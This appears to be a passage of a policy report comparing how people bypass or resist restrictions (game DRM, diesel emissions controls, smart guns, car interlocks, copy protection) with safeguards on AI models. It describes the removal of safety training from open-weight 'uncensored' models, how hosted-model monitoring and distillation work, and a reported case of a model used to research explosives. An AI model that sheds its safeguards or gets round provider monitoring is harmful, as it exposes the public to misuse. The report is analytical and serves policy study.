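On September 14 the Austrian company behind Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in California over 26 games. Van der Sar writes in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that this was apparently the first time the company had sued a cracker in an American court. The company doesn't own the games, so it can't sue for copying them, but section 1201 lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue. If the court counted one act per game, the maximum standard award would be $65,000. An injunction might be worth more, because it would make it easier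 to get accounts and download links removed.

DenuvOwO, which the suit did not name, disbanded within two weeks. Voices38 wrote that everything would continue as normal. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that by late November the company still did not have the cracker's name. The chat service Discord had only a deleted account with no contact details, and Reddit refused to hand over anything. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, supplied records for seven accounts, with seven email addresses and logins or billing details from several countries. Somebody had apparently deleted one of those accounts on the day the court approved the request. Voices38 kept releasing games, the latest only days before the report.

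The suit therefore seems to have deterred people it wasn't aimed at, while its target carried on. Losing even one group matters when so few can do the work, but the effect may not last. A forum user quoted by Sobiraj believes that DenuvOwO's releases contain the code for its method. If so, others could take over. *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (Tagliaferri, 2026) reports that cracks continued after the group closed.

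Release lists count cracked games, but they don't measure how many people play the pirated copies or how many of those people would otherwise have paid.

### Diesel pickups without emissions controls

Removing emissions controls from diesel pickups is a large trade, in which each truck needs its own parts, software and labor. Owners do it to gain power, use less fuel or avoid expensive repairs. In 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, or roughly 15 percent of those originally built with them. It expected these trucks to emit 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes. The estimate comes from the agency's investigations of companies in the trade, so it probably leaves out sales by companies it never investigated. Enforcement has mostly targeted sellers and workshops.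 In 2023 the government sued eBay over more than 343,000 devices sold on its site, but a judge dismissed the case a year later because federal law shields websites from liability for what their users post. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, though civil cases could continue.

### Altered AI models

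Many people publish open-weight models whose safeguards they or others have removed. Researchers usually call these models "uncensored". Several counts of them exist, and they differ because they cover different things.

| Count | Data up to | What it covers | Number | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Spring 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 | From 42 new ones a month in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025 |
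| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Entries found by keyword | 8,608 | Rapid in late 2024, slower by mid-2025 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Altered models, and compressed copies of them | 3,471 and 8,164 | From about 89 new altered models a month to about 338 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one popular method | Over 6,000 | About 600 in 2024 |

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the main public model repository for altered models, using terms such as "uncensored". The terms also included "roleplay", so some of the results may be models adapted for fiction. To check that the alterations worked, Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models, not randomly sampled, on unsafe requests. They complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for five unaltered models.

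The entries had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding about a tenth of the entries, for which no figure was available. One popular ordinary model alone had 38.4 million. Altered models therefore made up a small share of all downloads, even though the count may be too broad.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. That is four times Sokhansanj's figure, from data that end earlier. The main reason is probably that they counted models that never had safeguards. Their most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model that its developer released without safeguards. The ten most popular entries account for nearly half of the downloads, and only 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000. The highest numbers are therefore mostly a count of something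 other than people removing safeguards.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates altered models from the copies that other people compress to run on home computers. Production of altered models nearly quadrupled after November 2025, when a new program reduced the work to a single command. NPR reports that altering a model can take only minutes on a laptop that costs about $400. The number of people publishing altered models rose from about 640 to over 1,055, so much of the increase came from individuals making more of them. The repository's rapid growth would have produced some increase anyway. The counts also rely on a language model that classified each entry once, with no human check.

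Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies, and five accounts served 61 percent of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. 10a Labs argues that removing the original models would achieve little despite this concentration, because the copies would remain in other accounts and on other sites. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from the repository with all its models. 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 copies survive elsewhere but doesn't show how many do. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied had spread to other platforms, which gives the general argument some support.

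### Why downloads don't measure harm

A download counter records file transfers, so it doesn't measure how many people use a model. A program that runs on rented computers may fetch the same model each time it starts on a new one, so one user can account for hundreds of downloads. An online service built on a single download can also serve thousands of people. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that used such models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

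The published figures are hard to reconcile. In Sokhansanj's data, one account that specializes in compressed copies had 9.2 million downloads, but the main compressed format had only 2.76 million in the part of the data where the format was clear.

What people use altered models for matters more than how many there are. Of 1,643 software projects that 10a Labs found using them, 37 percent were general chatbots and 16 percent were security tools, which both attackers and defenders use. A classifier labeled a quarter of all the projects as explicitly malicious. Erotic role-play is also a common use, and some users dislike refusals.

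Evidence of serious misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. Even if the claim is true, the model's answer may have been wrong or available elsewhere. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't check what they ask it. The most dangerous users may not appear in any count, since they can alter an ordinary model themselves and never publish it.

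### Which bypasses people sell

| Bypass | Usual form | What mostly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Console chips | Product, often with installation | Work on every console, and prosecution of sellers |
| Removal of diesel controls | Product or workshop service | Work on every truck, and penalties for sellers |
| Denuvo cracks | Free file | The very small number of people who can make them |
| Altered AI models | Free file, with some paid services | The computer needed to run them |
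| Interlock tampering | Rare | Regular inspection, and the ease of driving another car |
| Smart gun bypass | Demonstration | Few smart guns, and plenty of ordinary ones |

People can charge for a bypass when each customer needs something that is hard to copy, such as a chip or an afternoon's work on a truck. A file is harder to charge for, because the first buyer can give it to everyone else. People who make free files may work for status, donations or enjoyment instead. Voices38, for example, publishes cryptocurrency addresses with each release. Altered AI models fall partly in between, because running a large one takes a powerful computer. One company commissioned an altered model and sells access to it over the internet, while volunteers have published 73 copies of the same model for free.

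Interlocks seem less likely than diesel emissions controls to support a trade in bypass parts, even though many drivers have an interlock they don't want and each would need a separate bypass. A technician regularly inspects an interlock, while in much of the United States nobody checks the emissions controls on a pickup. An interlock order also ends eventually, and until then the driver can borrow a car for an evening, whereas the owner of a diesel truck uses it every day for years.

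Game cracks and altered AI models are both free files, but far fewer people make game cracks. When DenuvOwO disbanded, one of the few sources of new bypasses disappeared. If a similar lawsuit drove out ten people who alter AI models, more than a thousand others would remain, and most of their work now takes no special skill.

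## Political resistance to restrictions: case histories

Drivers who borrow a car to avoid an interlock and gamers who download a crack escape a restriction only for themselves. Opponents can also try to remove a restriction for everyone, by boycotting the company that sells it or persuading a legislature to repeal it. The evidence on such campaigns comes from case histories, which rarely prove what caused an outcome but can weaken an explanation, for instance by showing that the supposed cause came after the effect.

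### The Smith & Wesson boycott

In early 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, faced more than 30 lawsuits, mostly from cities that wanted gun companies to pay the costs of gun violence. In March it signed an agreement with the Clinton administration to get out of them. The company would spend 2 percent of its firearms revenue on smart gun technology and, according to the U.S. Treasury Department, put the technology in all newly designed guns within three years. It also promised locks on every gun, hidden serial numbers and a code of conduct for its dealers.

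The chief lobbyist of the National Rifle Association (NRA) called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" (NRA-ILA, *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out*, 2000). Gun owners began a boycott. Glock, which had briefly joined the talks, considered signing a similar agreement but refused within days.

Smith & Wesson's sales fell by roughly half, according to a company spokesman cited in the Associated Press article *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account by critics of the gun industry, puts the fall at nearly 40 percent. The company laid off about 125 workers, and its chief executive lost his job. Its British owner, which had bought the company for $112.5 million in 1987, sold it for $15 million in May 2001. The Bush administration abandoned the agreement, which nobody had ever enforced.

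The sale price makes the boycott look more destructive than it was. The buyer took on the remaining lawsuits and, according to Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), also guaranteed a $30 million debt the company owed its former owner. Handgun sales were also falling nationwide. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* cites one large Georgia shop where sales had dropped about 20 percent in a year. If the whole market fell that much, Smith & Wesson still sold 25 to 38 percent less than it otherwise would have, a severe loss for any manufacturer.

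It is less clear that gun owners were punishing the company for smart guns. The agreement had many other terms, and critics complained that its dealer code covered every gun in the shop, including other makers' guns. The new owner, Saf-T-Hammer, made trigger locks and planned to add them to Smith & Wesson's products. Customers apparently objected more to a government deal made under threat of lawsuits than to safety devices themselves.

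The boycott didn't end Smith & Wesson's smart gun work either, but the company was willing to continue mainly while the government paid. In December 2000, months into the boycott, it agreed to share the technology with Remington. In the year to April 2002, it spent $1.9 million on developing new products, of which the National Institute of Justice reimbursed $1.3 million for the smart gun. The remaining $600,000 was about half of what the abandoned agreement would have required for smart guns alone.

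### New Jersey's countdown

New Jersey tried to create a market for smart guns by promising to ban dealers from selling other new handguns after a smart gun became available. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, passed in 2002, the attorney general had to report every six months on whether one was available. A smart gun counted as available once a manufacturer had delivered one production model to a dealer in any American state. Two years after a positive report, the state police would start preparing a list of approved models, which could take six months. About six months after that, or roughly three years after the report, New Jersey dealers could sell no new handguns except those on the list and antiques.

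The law exempted guns for the police, the military and certain shooting competitions. It also required smart guns to be as reliable as the industry expected ordinary handguns to be, in an attempt to answer the most common objection. But the countdown gave gun owners in New Jersey, and sympathizers elsewhere, a reason to stop the first sale wherever it happened.

That first sale nearly happened in 2014, when two dealers planned to offer the Armatix iP1, one near Los Angeles in February and the other in Rockville, Maryland, in May. Parloff (2015), in *Smart gun leader is in chapter-11 style restructuring*, reports that boycotts and death threats stopped both within days, and that many protesters cited New Jersey's law. The Christian Science Monitor's *Death threats stop gun store from selling 'smart' gun* describes a wider fear that the gun was a "Trojan horse" for mandates elsewhere.

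In November 2014, New Jersey's *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* concluded that the iP1 didn't meet the law's definition of a smart gun, because anyone could fire it when it was within 10 inches of its watch. The iP1 would therefore not have started the countdown. But this ruling came six months after the Maryland dealer backed down, and the protesters could not have relied on it, because the law listed radio tags as an acceptable technology.

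Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who had sponsored the law, later campaigned for years to replace it. The replacement, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019), lets dealers keep selling ordinary handguns. A commission sets standards and keeps a list of approved smart guns. Within 60 days of the first listing, every dealer must offer at least one approved model, display it conspicuously and put up a sign explaining its features. Dealers who don't comply risk a fine of up to $500 for a first offense, a fine of up to $1,000 for a second and a six-month license suspension for a third. An earlier draft let small shops apply for an exemption, but the legislature removed that provision.

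Even this milder requirement had not taken effect by 2025. The Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission first met in 2022 and approved its criteria in June 2023. Its *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria* (2023) require the application to come from the manufacturer's side, so each company can keep its own gun from being listed. Kloepfer testified in April 2025 that Biofire had not submitted its pistol and would not, because a listing would force every gun shop in the state to stock it. Biofire wants those shops as allies. Weinberg had told The Trace (2023) that makers should care more about developing a good product than about what shops must carry. Either of the other two companies now selling smart guns could still bring the requirement into force by getting a model approved.

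### Did the mandate hold smart guns back?

Kloepfer says the 2002 law "froze" the field by antagonizing gun owners and scaring off investors. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board finds some support for this in its annual reports. It had almost nothing new to describe for years, until the past few years, roughly when New Jersey repealed the mandate. Some supporters of smart guns also blame the law. Bryan Miller, who helped lead the campaign for it, told WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* that gun companies knew how to make smart guns but refused to because of the law's countdown.

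The timing fits less well on closer inspection. Kloepfer started working on smart guns around 2012 and founded Biofire, now the most prominent company in the field, in 2016, while the mandate was in force. Biofire delivered its first guns in 2024, five years after the repeal, but the engineering may simply have taken that long. Kloepfer puts the development cost at tens of millions of dollars and says Biofire has raised over $50 million, without saying how much of it arrived before 2019. New Jersey once set aside $1 million for smart gun research, in a year when the federal government set aside $5 million. The combined $6 million would not have paid for the development of a gun like Biofire's.

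Some developers were struggling before the law could have been the cause. Steve Morton, an entrepreneur in Connecticut, told WHYY after the 2012 Newtown shooting that he had given up more than a decade earlier, after being ridiculed and harassed and because he feared going broke. The law was new or not yet passed when he stopped. Armatix lost €11 million in 2011 and €3 million in 2012, before anyone threatened its American dealers. Its pistol was also expensive and fired a small cartridge.

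Armatix's later experience is weak evidence of how much the mandate mattered. From January 2015 the company sold the iP1 through a dealer in Nebraska, after the attorney general had ruled that the gun would not trigger the mandate. The gun did not become a commercial success even without that legal risk, and by May Armatix was in restructuring proceedings in Germany. But a few months is too short to judge demand, and the previous year's threats may still have deterred other shops.

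If the countdown was the main thing keeping the large manufacturers out of the smart gun market, at least one should have come back after 2019, but none has announced plans to. They may fear the rule on stocking smart guns, or a new mandate, but they would also stay away if they expected few customers and many complaints about reliability.

Comparing states can't isolate the effect of New Jersey's law, because a sale anywhere in the country would have started the countdown. The law probably delayed the first retail sales, since two dealers agreed to sell the iP1 and then backed out under pressure that many protesters linked to the law. It is much less likely that the law alone held the technology back for 17 years, because prototypes were unreliable, money was short and most gun owners were unenthusiastic. A reasonable guess is that it delayed the field by a few years and lost it a good deal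 of goodwill. The law was supposed to speed up development, and it failed to do so.

### The seat-belt interlock

American carmakers had to install seat belts from the late 1960s, but only 12 to 15 percent of people wore them. Federal regulators wanted airbags or belts that fastened themselves, but neither was ready. As a stopgap, from August 1973 they required most new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seat had buckled up.

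It worked, at least at first. Belt use rose to about 60 percent by some reports, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). That review credits belts with cutting the risk of death in a crash by about 45 percent for people in the front of a car. If so, raising belt use from 15 to 60 percent would cut their deaths by about 22 percent, assuming the new users were as likely to crash as everyone else. (Modern belts are better than those of 1973, so the true figure was probably lower.)

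The seat belts in cars with the required ignition interlock were clumsy and uncomfortable, and the sensors that detected passengers were unreliable. Some drivers disabled the system, and others complained to their representatives. In October 1974, about 14 months after the rule took effect, Congress barred regulators from requiring either an interlock or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The NHTSA, the traffic safety agency, deleted the requirement two days later. The ban was still in the U.S. Code in 2009.

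The reaction makes more sense given that only 15 percent of drivers wore seat belts and no state then required them to. An interlock would have interfered with the other 85 percent or so. By 2002 belt use had reached about 75 percent, largely because states had passed belt laws and publicized their enforcement, so the same interlock would have bothered only about a quarter of drivers. Yet carmakers were still wary. They were free to install interlocks, but in 2004 none was developing one.

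The failure may have had as much to do with the design as with the principle. In an IIHS study described in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80 percent of participants accepted an interlock on the gearshift, which lets the engine start but keeps the car from moving off. Only 32 percent favored one on the ignition. Both make people buckle up before they drive, but the gearshift version lets them warm up the car or move their bags around first. It was also new to participants, so they had no bad memories of it.

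### Alcohol detection in every new car

Ignition interlocks for drunk drivers are more intrusive than the seat-belt interlock because they involve breath tests, fees and inspections. Yet every American state has adopted them for at least some offenders, without a backlash on the scale of the one against the seat-belt interlock in 1974.

Sober drivers have suffered from alcohol interlocks' mistakes, including false alarms from the early semiconductor sensors. They can also be stranded after a missed inspection, because the car eventually won't start, even if the service company couldn't provide the inspection. Still, nobody persuaded Congress to ban the device. The public seems to tolerate such failures because the people affected are mostly offenders, and the usual alternative is losing the right to drive.

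A provision of the 2021 infrastructure law removes that distinction. It directs the traffic safety agency to require all new passenger cars to have technology that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. A passive system might monitor the driver's eyes and steering, or measure alcohol in the air or through the skin, without the driver having to blow into a device.

The law doesn't require a remote shutoff or any report to the police, so it is misleading to call this a "kill switch" that the government could use to stop people's cars, as opponents do. The worry that a car could wrongly identify a sober driver as drunk is much better founded. In November 2023 the House of Representatives voted 229 to 201 against an amendment from Thomas Massie of Kentucky to block money for the rule. The agency asked for public comment in January 2024, then missed the law's November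 2024 deadline for a final rule.

Mistakes matter far more when the device is in every car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is started 1,000 times a year and its detector wrongly blocks one sober start in 10,000. Each car would then wrongly lock out its driver about once in ten years. With 300,000 offender interlocks, there would be 30,000 false lockouts a year. With 250 million cars, there would be 25 million a year, or about 68,000 a day, and some of those drivers would be trying to get to a hospital.

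The federal test for offender interlocks is far too lenient to show that a detector is good enough for all drivers. A device that wrongly blocked 1 start in 100 would still pass a round of 20 alcohol-free trials about 82 percent of the time. Engineers would need hundreds of thousands of trials instead.

The possible benefit of universal detection is larger too. Most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no recent conviction, so they wouldn't be under an order to install a device. Drivers couldn't avoid universal detection by borrowing a newer car, but they could keep an old one, and replacing the whole fleet would take decades. For most of that time, buyers of new cars would bear the inconvenience while some of the riskiest drivers went without the device.

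### Sony BMG's hidden software

In 2005, the record company Sony BMG put copy protection on its music CDs, though no law required it to. When a customer played one on a Windows computer, the disc installed software to limit copying. One of the two systems Sony BMG used, called XCP, also hid itself with a rootkit, which conceals files from the computer's owner and from security programs.

Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, found XCP hidden on his own machine and described it publicly on October 31, 2005. The software concealed any file whose name began with certain characters, including files unrelated to Sony BMG. Within about two weeks, malicious programs were using it to hide. Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another security hole. By mid-November the company had sold about two million of the discs and was recalling them.

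Lawsuits followed quickly. Sony BMG settled class actions in 2006 by offering replacement discs and either free downloads or a small payment. It paid Texas and California $750,000 each that December, and other states soon afterwards. In January 2007 it agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to pay customers up to $150 for damage to their computers.

Buyers had put up with some copy protection before, and many still do. But XCP harmed paying customers without their informed consent and did nothing to people who downloaded the same songs illegally, so an unprotected pirated file was arguably the safer product. Its discovery depended heavily on one skilled customer, Russinovich. XCP had been on sale for months before he looked, and most buyers would never have found it. Once they knew about it, Sony BMG had no legislature or regulator to share the blame with and gave in within weeks.

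### Printers and AI chips

Two newer proposals would put restrictions into general-purpose tools. In early 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to have technology that blocks the printing of guns and gun parts, and legislators in other states introduced similar bills. The printer, or a service it connects to, would compare each design with known gun parts and block any match.

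A 3D printer receives only the shape of an object, and many gun parts resemble brackets, tubes and springs that people print for other reasons. Software strict enough to catch slightly altered gun parts would also block some innocent designs. The restriction would affect every printer owner, though hardly any of them want to print a gun, and those who do could use an older printer or build one from ordinary components. Hobbyists also worry that mandatory checks would eliminate printers that run freely modifiable software, or would allow others to see what they print.

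The other proposal concerns the chips used to train and run AI models. The US government restricts exports of the most powerful ones, especially to China, and smugglers get around the rules by shipping chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify an exported chip's location. A chip could, for example, exchange signals with servers in known places. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance.

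Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, treats location checks and kill switches as closely related, although checking a chip's location doesn't switch it off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. A flaw in a shutoff built into every chip would endanger hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain whether the chips it sold in China contained such features, and Chinese customers are unlikely to buy a chip that they think the US government can disable.

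Yet in December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their location. Nvidia and Biofire both offer a restriction or check as an option and fight any attempt to make it compulsory. Optional software is of little use for smuggled chips, since a smuggler won't install it.

### What separates the accepted from the rejected

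| Case | Whom it is meant to stop | Who bears the cost of errors | Fear of something wider | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender interlocks | People caught driving drunk | Mostly the same people, and relatives who share the car | Little | All states allow or require them for some offenders |
| Seat-belt interlock | Unbelted people in new cars | Anyone who bought a new car | It already applied to nearly all new cars | Congress ended it after 14 months |
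| Smith & Wesson agreement | Thieves, children and illegal buyers | Dealers and ordinary buyers | Strong | Boycott; never enforced |
| New Jersey's 2002 law | Unauthorized users of a gun | Owners whose gun fails to fire | Written into the law | Never took effect; replaced in 2019 |
| Sony BMG's software | People who copy music | Paying customers | Little | Recall and settlements |
| 2021 impaired-driving law | Impaired drivers | Sober drivers | Remote control by the government | Agency missed its 2024 deadline |
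| 3D-printer bills | People who print guns | Everyone else with a printer | Surveillance, and loss of open software | Proposed in 2026 |
| Chip location checks | Smugglers | Lawful buyers | Kill switches | Proposed in 2025; Nvidia objects to a mandate |

Unlike the rejected restrictions, offender interlocks apply to people who have broken the law, rarely inconvenience anyone else, and affect a group that few people expect to join. With so few cases, the table can't show which of these differences matters most. It also includes only restrictions that people fought over, which leaves out many others, such as the child-resistant lighter.

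The cases where these features don't occur together are more informative. Customers rejected Sony BMG's software even though nobody expected the government to require it, so harm to innocent people can be enough to provoke resistance without any fear of a mandate. The iP1 was almost the reverse. No one had to buy the gun, and its failures would have hurt only people who chose to use it, but fear of a mandate, whether or not it was correct, was enough to bring death threats.

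A company benefits from promising that its product will stay voluntary, but the promise is hard to keep because a legislature can make the product compulsory once it works. New Jersey had announced in advance that it would do so. Kloepfer tries to make the promise credible by refusing to submit Biofire's gun to New Jersey and by testifying against mandates elsewhere.

Political organization could explain some of the same outcomes. Gun owners had the NRA, and car buyers in 1974 were a large share of all voters. People convicted of drunk driving have few defenders and strong opponents, including the families of crash victims. A restriction may survive even if it works badly, provided it affects only an unpopular minority. Annoying the majority every day may also defeat a restriction that saves lives. The clearest example is the seat-belt interlock, which lasted 14 months although it reportedly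 raised belt use about fourfold.

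## How far the comparison carries to AI models

The older technologies suggest four lessons for AI safeguards. Much of a restriction's effect comes from supervision. Restricting one tool achieves less when people can switch to another. A protection that eventually fails can still be worth having for the delay it causes, and burdens on legitimate users increase resistance to the restriction. Whether a lesson holds for an AI model depends mostly on who has the model's weights.

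| Lesson | Hosted model | Open-weight model with refusal training | Open-weight model trained without hazardous material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision does much of the work | Holds, but penalties are weak | Fails, unless a company runs the model for others | Fails too, though this restriction depends on it less |
| Substitution limits a single restricted tool | Holds, but the substitutes are usually some months behind | Holds | Holds, if similar models contain the missing knowledge |
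| Delay can be worth having | Holds if defenders use the time | Refusals add almost no delay | Possibly holds; nobody has measured it |
| Costs to legitimate users feed resistance | Complaints, but few signs of lost business | Users can remove the refusals instead of protesting | Specialists bear most of the cost |

### Supervision

The provider of a hosted model can monitor its customers more closely than a court monitors drivers with ignition interlocks. A technician may not read an interlock's log for a month, but a provider can respond within seconds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs automated checks on every request to Claude Fable 5. If a check flags a request, for instance as an attempt to build malware, a less capable Claude model may answer instead.

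Penalties are harder to apply to users of AI models. An interlock program identifies each driver by name and can extend the order or suspend the license. A provider can close an account, but the customer may open another or go to a competitor. Unlike a court, the provider also loses revenue when it imposes this penalty. There seems to be no experiment like the third Maryland trial for hosted models, so it is unclear how much misuse closer monitoring would prevent.

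Providers of hosted models also have to monitor far more innocent users. Everyone under an interlock order has already committed an offense, so a failed breath test is a strong sign of trouble. To use invented numbers, if one request in a million to a hosted model comes from someone planning serious harm, and a filter catches 99 percent of those requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 innocent requests for every dangerous one. The provider can automatically block all the flagged requests, but its staff can't investigate them all.

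Even without a hosted model's weights, competitors can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts in October 2026 and changed its models' interface to make distillation harder. It could do that because it still controlled the models, but it can't take back the answers the models have already given.

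Developers lose this control when they release a model's weights, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Some control remains over the largest open-weight models, because they need expensive hardware and many people use them through a hosting company, which could keep logs and close accounts. But users can choose a company that doesn't, and eventually they may not need one at all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best models that fit on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones.

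A model trained without dangerous data depends less on supervision. It is more like a gun sold without ammunition than a gun with a lock, because the user has to find the missing part elsewhere. Some supervision could therefore shift to those who hold the dangerous data, such as laboratories and journals. That would help only until someone retrained the model on such data and posted the result.

### Substitution

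A thief who can't unlock a smart gun can look for an ordinary one, which will shoot just as well. Someone refused by a leading hosted model can also switch to an unrestricted model, but it will usually be somewhat worse. The safeguard therefore withholds only the hosted model's extra capability. For an easy task, such as writing a fraudulent email, that extra capability may not matter.

People who switch to a substitute model may not even need to alter it. When AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models in 2026, the models' refusals barely hindered the tests. Both models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two hosted Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

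Substitution is a bigger problem for a developer who restricts an open-weight model. If one company filters hazardous biology out of its training data and another releases an equally capable model without filtering, attackers will download the unfiltered model. The first company has then gone to the trouble of filtering and prevented very little. OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss by pointing to a rival model. Every developer can make the same argument, so such a restriction has to cover all the leading developers to achieve much.

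A single country can't easily hold back open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a general index on December 3, 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States had blocked every American release, the gap would still have been 93 days. If all Chinese releases had stopped, and no other country had produced anything better than Ergo, the gap would have been 177 days.

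A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would have achieved less than that, because an attacker could ignore it or might live in another country. Controls on chips, such as location checks, might slow the training of future models but wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### Delay

Volckmann estimates that Denuvo can be worth buying if it goes uncracked for about 12 weeks, because a game earns most of its money early. A dangerous AI capability, by contrast, may be as useful to an attacker in five years as on the day it appears. In that case, a few months' delay helps mainly if defenders use the time.

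Hosted models have consistently reached each new level of hacking ability before open-weight models, and AISI calls the time in between a preparation window. Software companies can use the hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. Defenders get this head start at every new level as long as open-weight models stay behind.

How much it helps depends on how long the defense takes. If defenders have an ability *D* months before attackers do, and a defense takes *T* months to put in place, then

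months without a defense = *T* − *D*, or zero if *D* is larger

With a four-month head start, a software fix that takes three months is ready in time. A vaccine program that takes three years still leaves people undefended for 32 months instead of 36. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that sufficiently capable models might quickly help attackers make biological weapons from widely available materials, while the defense would take years even in the best case.

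Software defenders may have less time than they think, because a fix protects people only after they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which researchers used an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Safeguards can also take away defenders' head start. If a hosted model refuses to help a security team test its own network, the team has to wait, as attackers do, for a model that will, so trusted defenders need access that others don't have.

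Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI both measured the head start by comparing hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Who and when | What they compared | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
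| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range, but it comes from a different test. Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. None of the estimates measures how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

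The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. All the estimates count from a hosted model's public release, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that shares a private model with defenders can therefore give them a longer head start.

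Falling prices make it hard for cost alone to keep attackers out. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. For one PhD-level science exam, the cost fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

If attackers' costs fell at that rate, a safeguard that made an attack ten times as expensive would delay it by about 11 months. The price of a given ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 75-fold a year. At that rate, the same safeguard would delay the attack by only about six months. These estimates are rough because test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, laboratory equipment and skilled people don't become 13 times cheaper each year, and defenders pay less for AI too.

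Refusal training adds almost no delay to an open-weight model, since some alterations that remove it take only minutes. Filtering the training data might add more if the missing data are hard to find, but nobody has measured how long it would protect a leading model. A developer can more dependably give defenders time by hosting the model for some months before releasing its weights.

### When one misuse is enough

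Interlocks succeed by lowering the rate of drunk-driving crashes. A program that prevents a third of them saves many lives even though the other two thirds still happen. If an AI model could help somebody start a pandemic, what matters most is whether anyone succeeds at all.

Suppose 100 people try independently, each with a 1 percent chance of success (again invented numbers). The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, and a safeguard that stops half of them reduces it only to 39 percent. But if each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 percent, and the same safeguard halves it. An imperfect safeguard can therefore be useful even against a catastrophe, especially if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

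Safeguards mostly stop less skilled people, who are more likely to give up after a refusal, and many of them would have failed anyway. The benefit of stopping them depends on how much the model would have improved their chances.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of what novices might gain if AI models' safety filters failed. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

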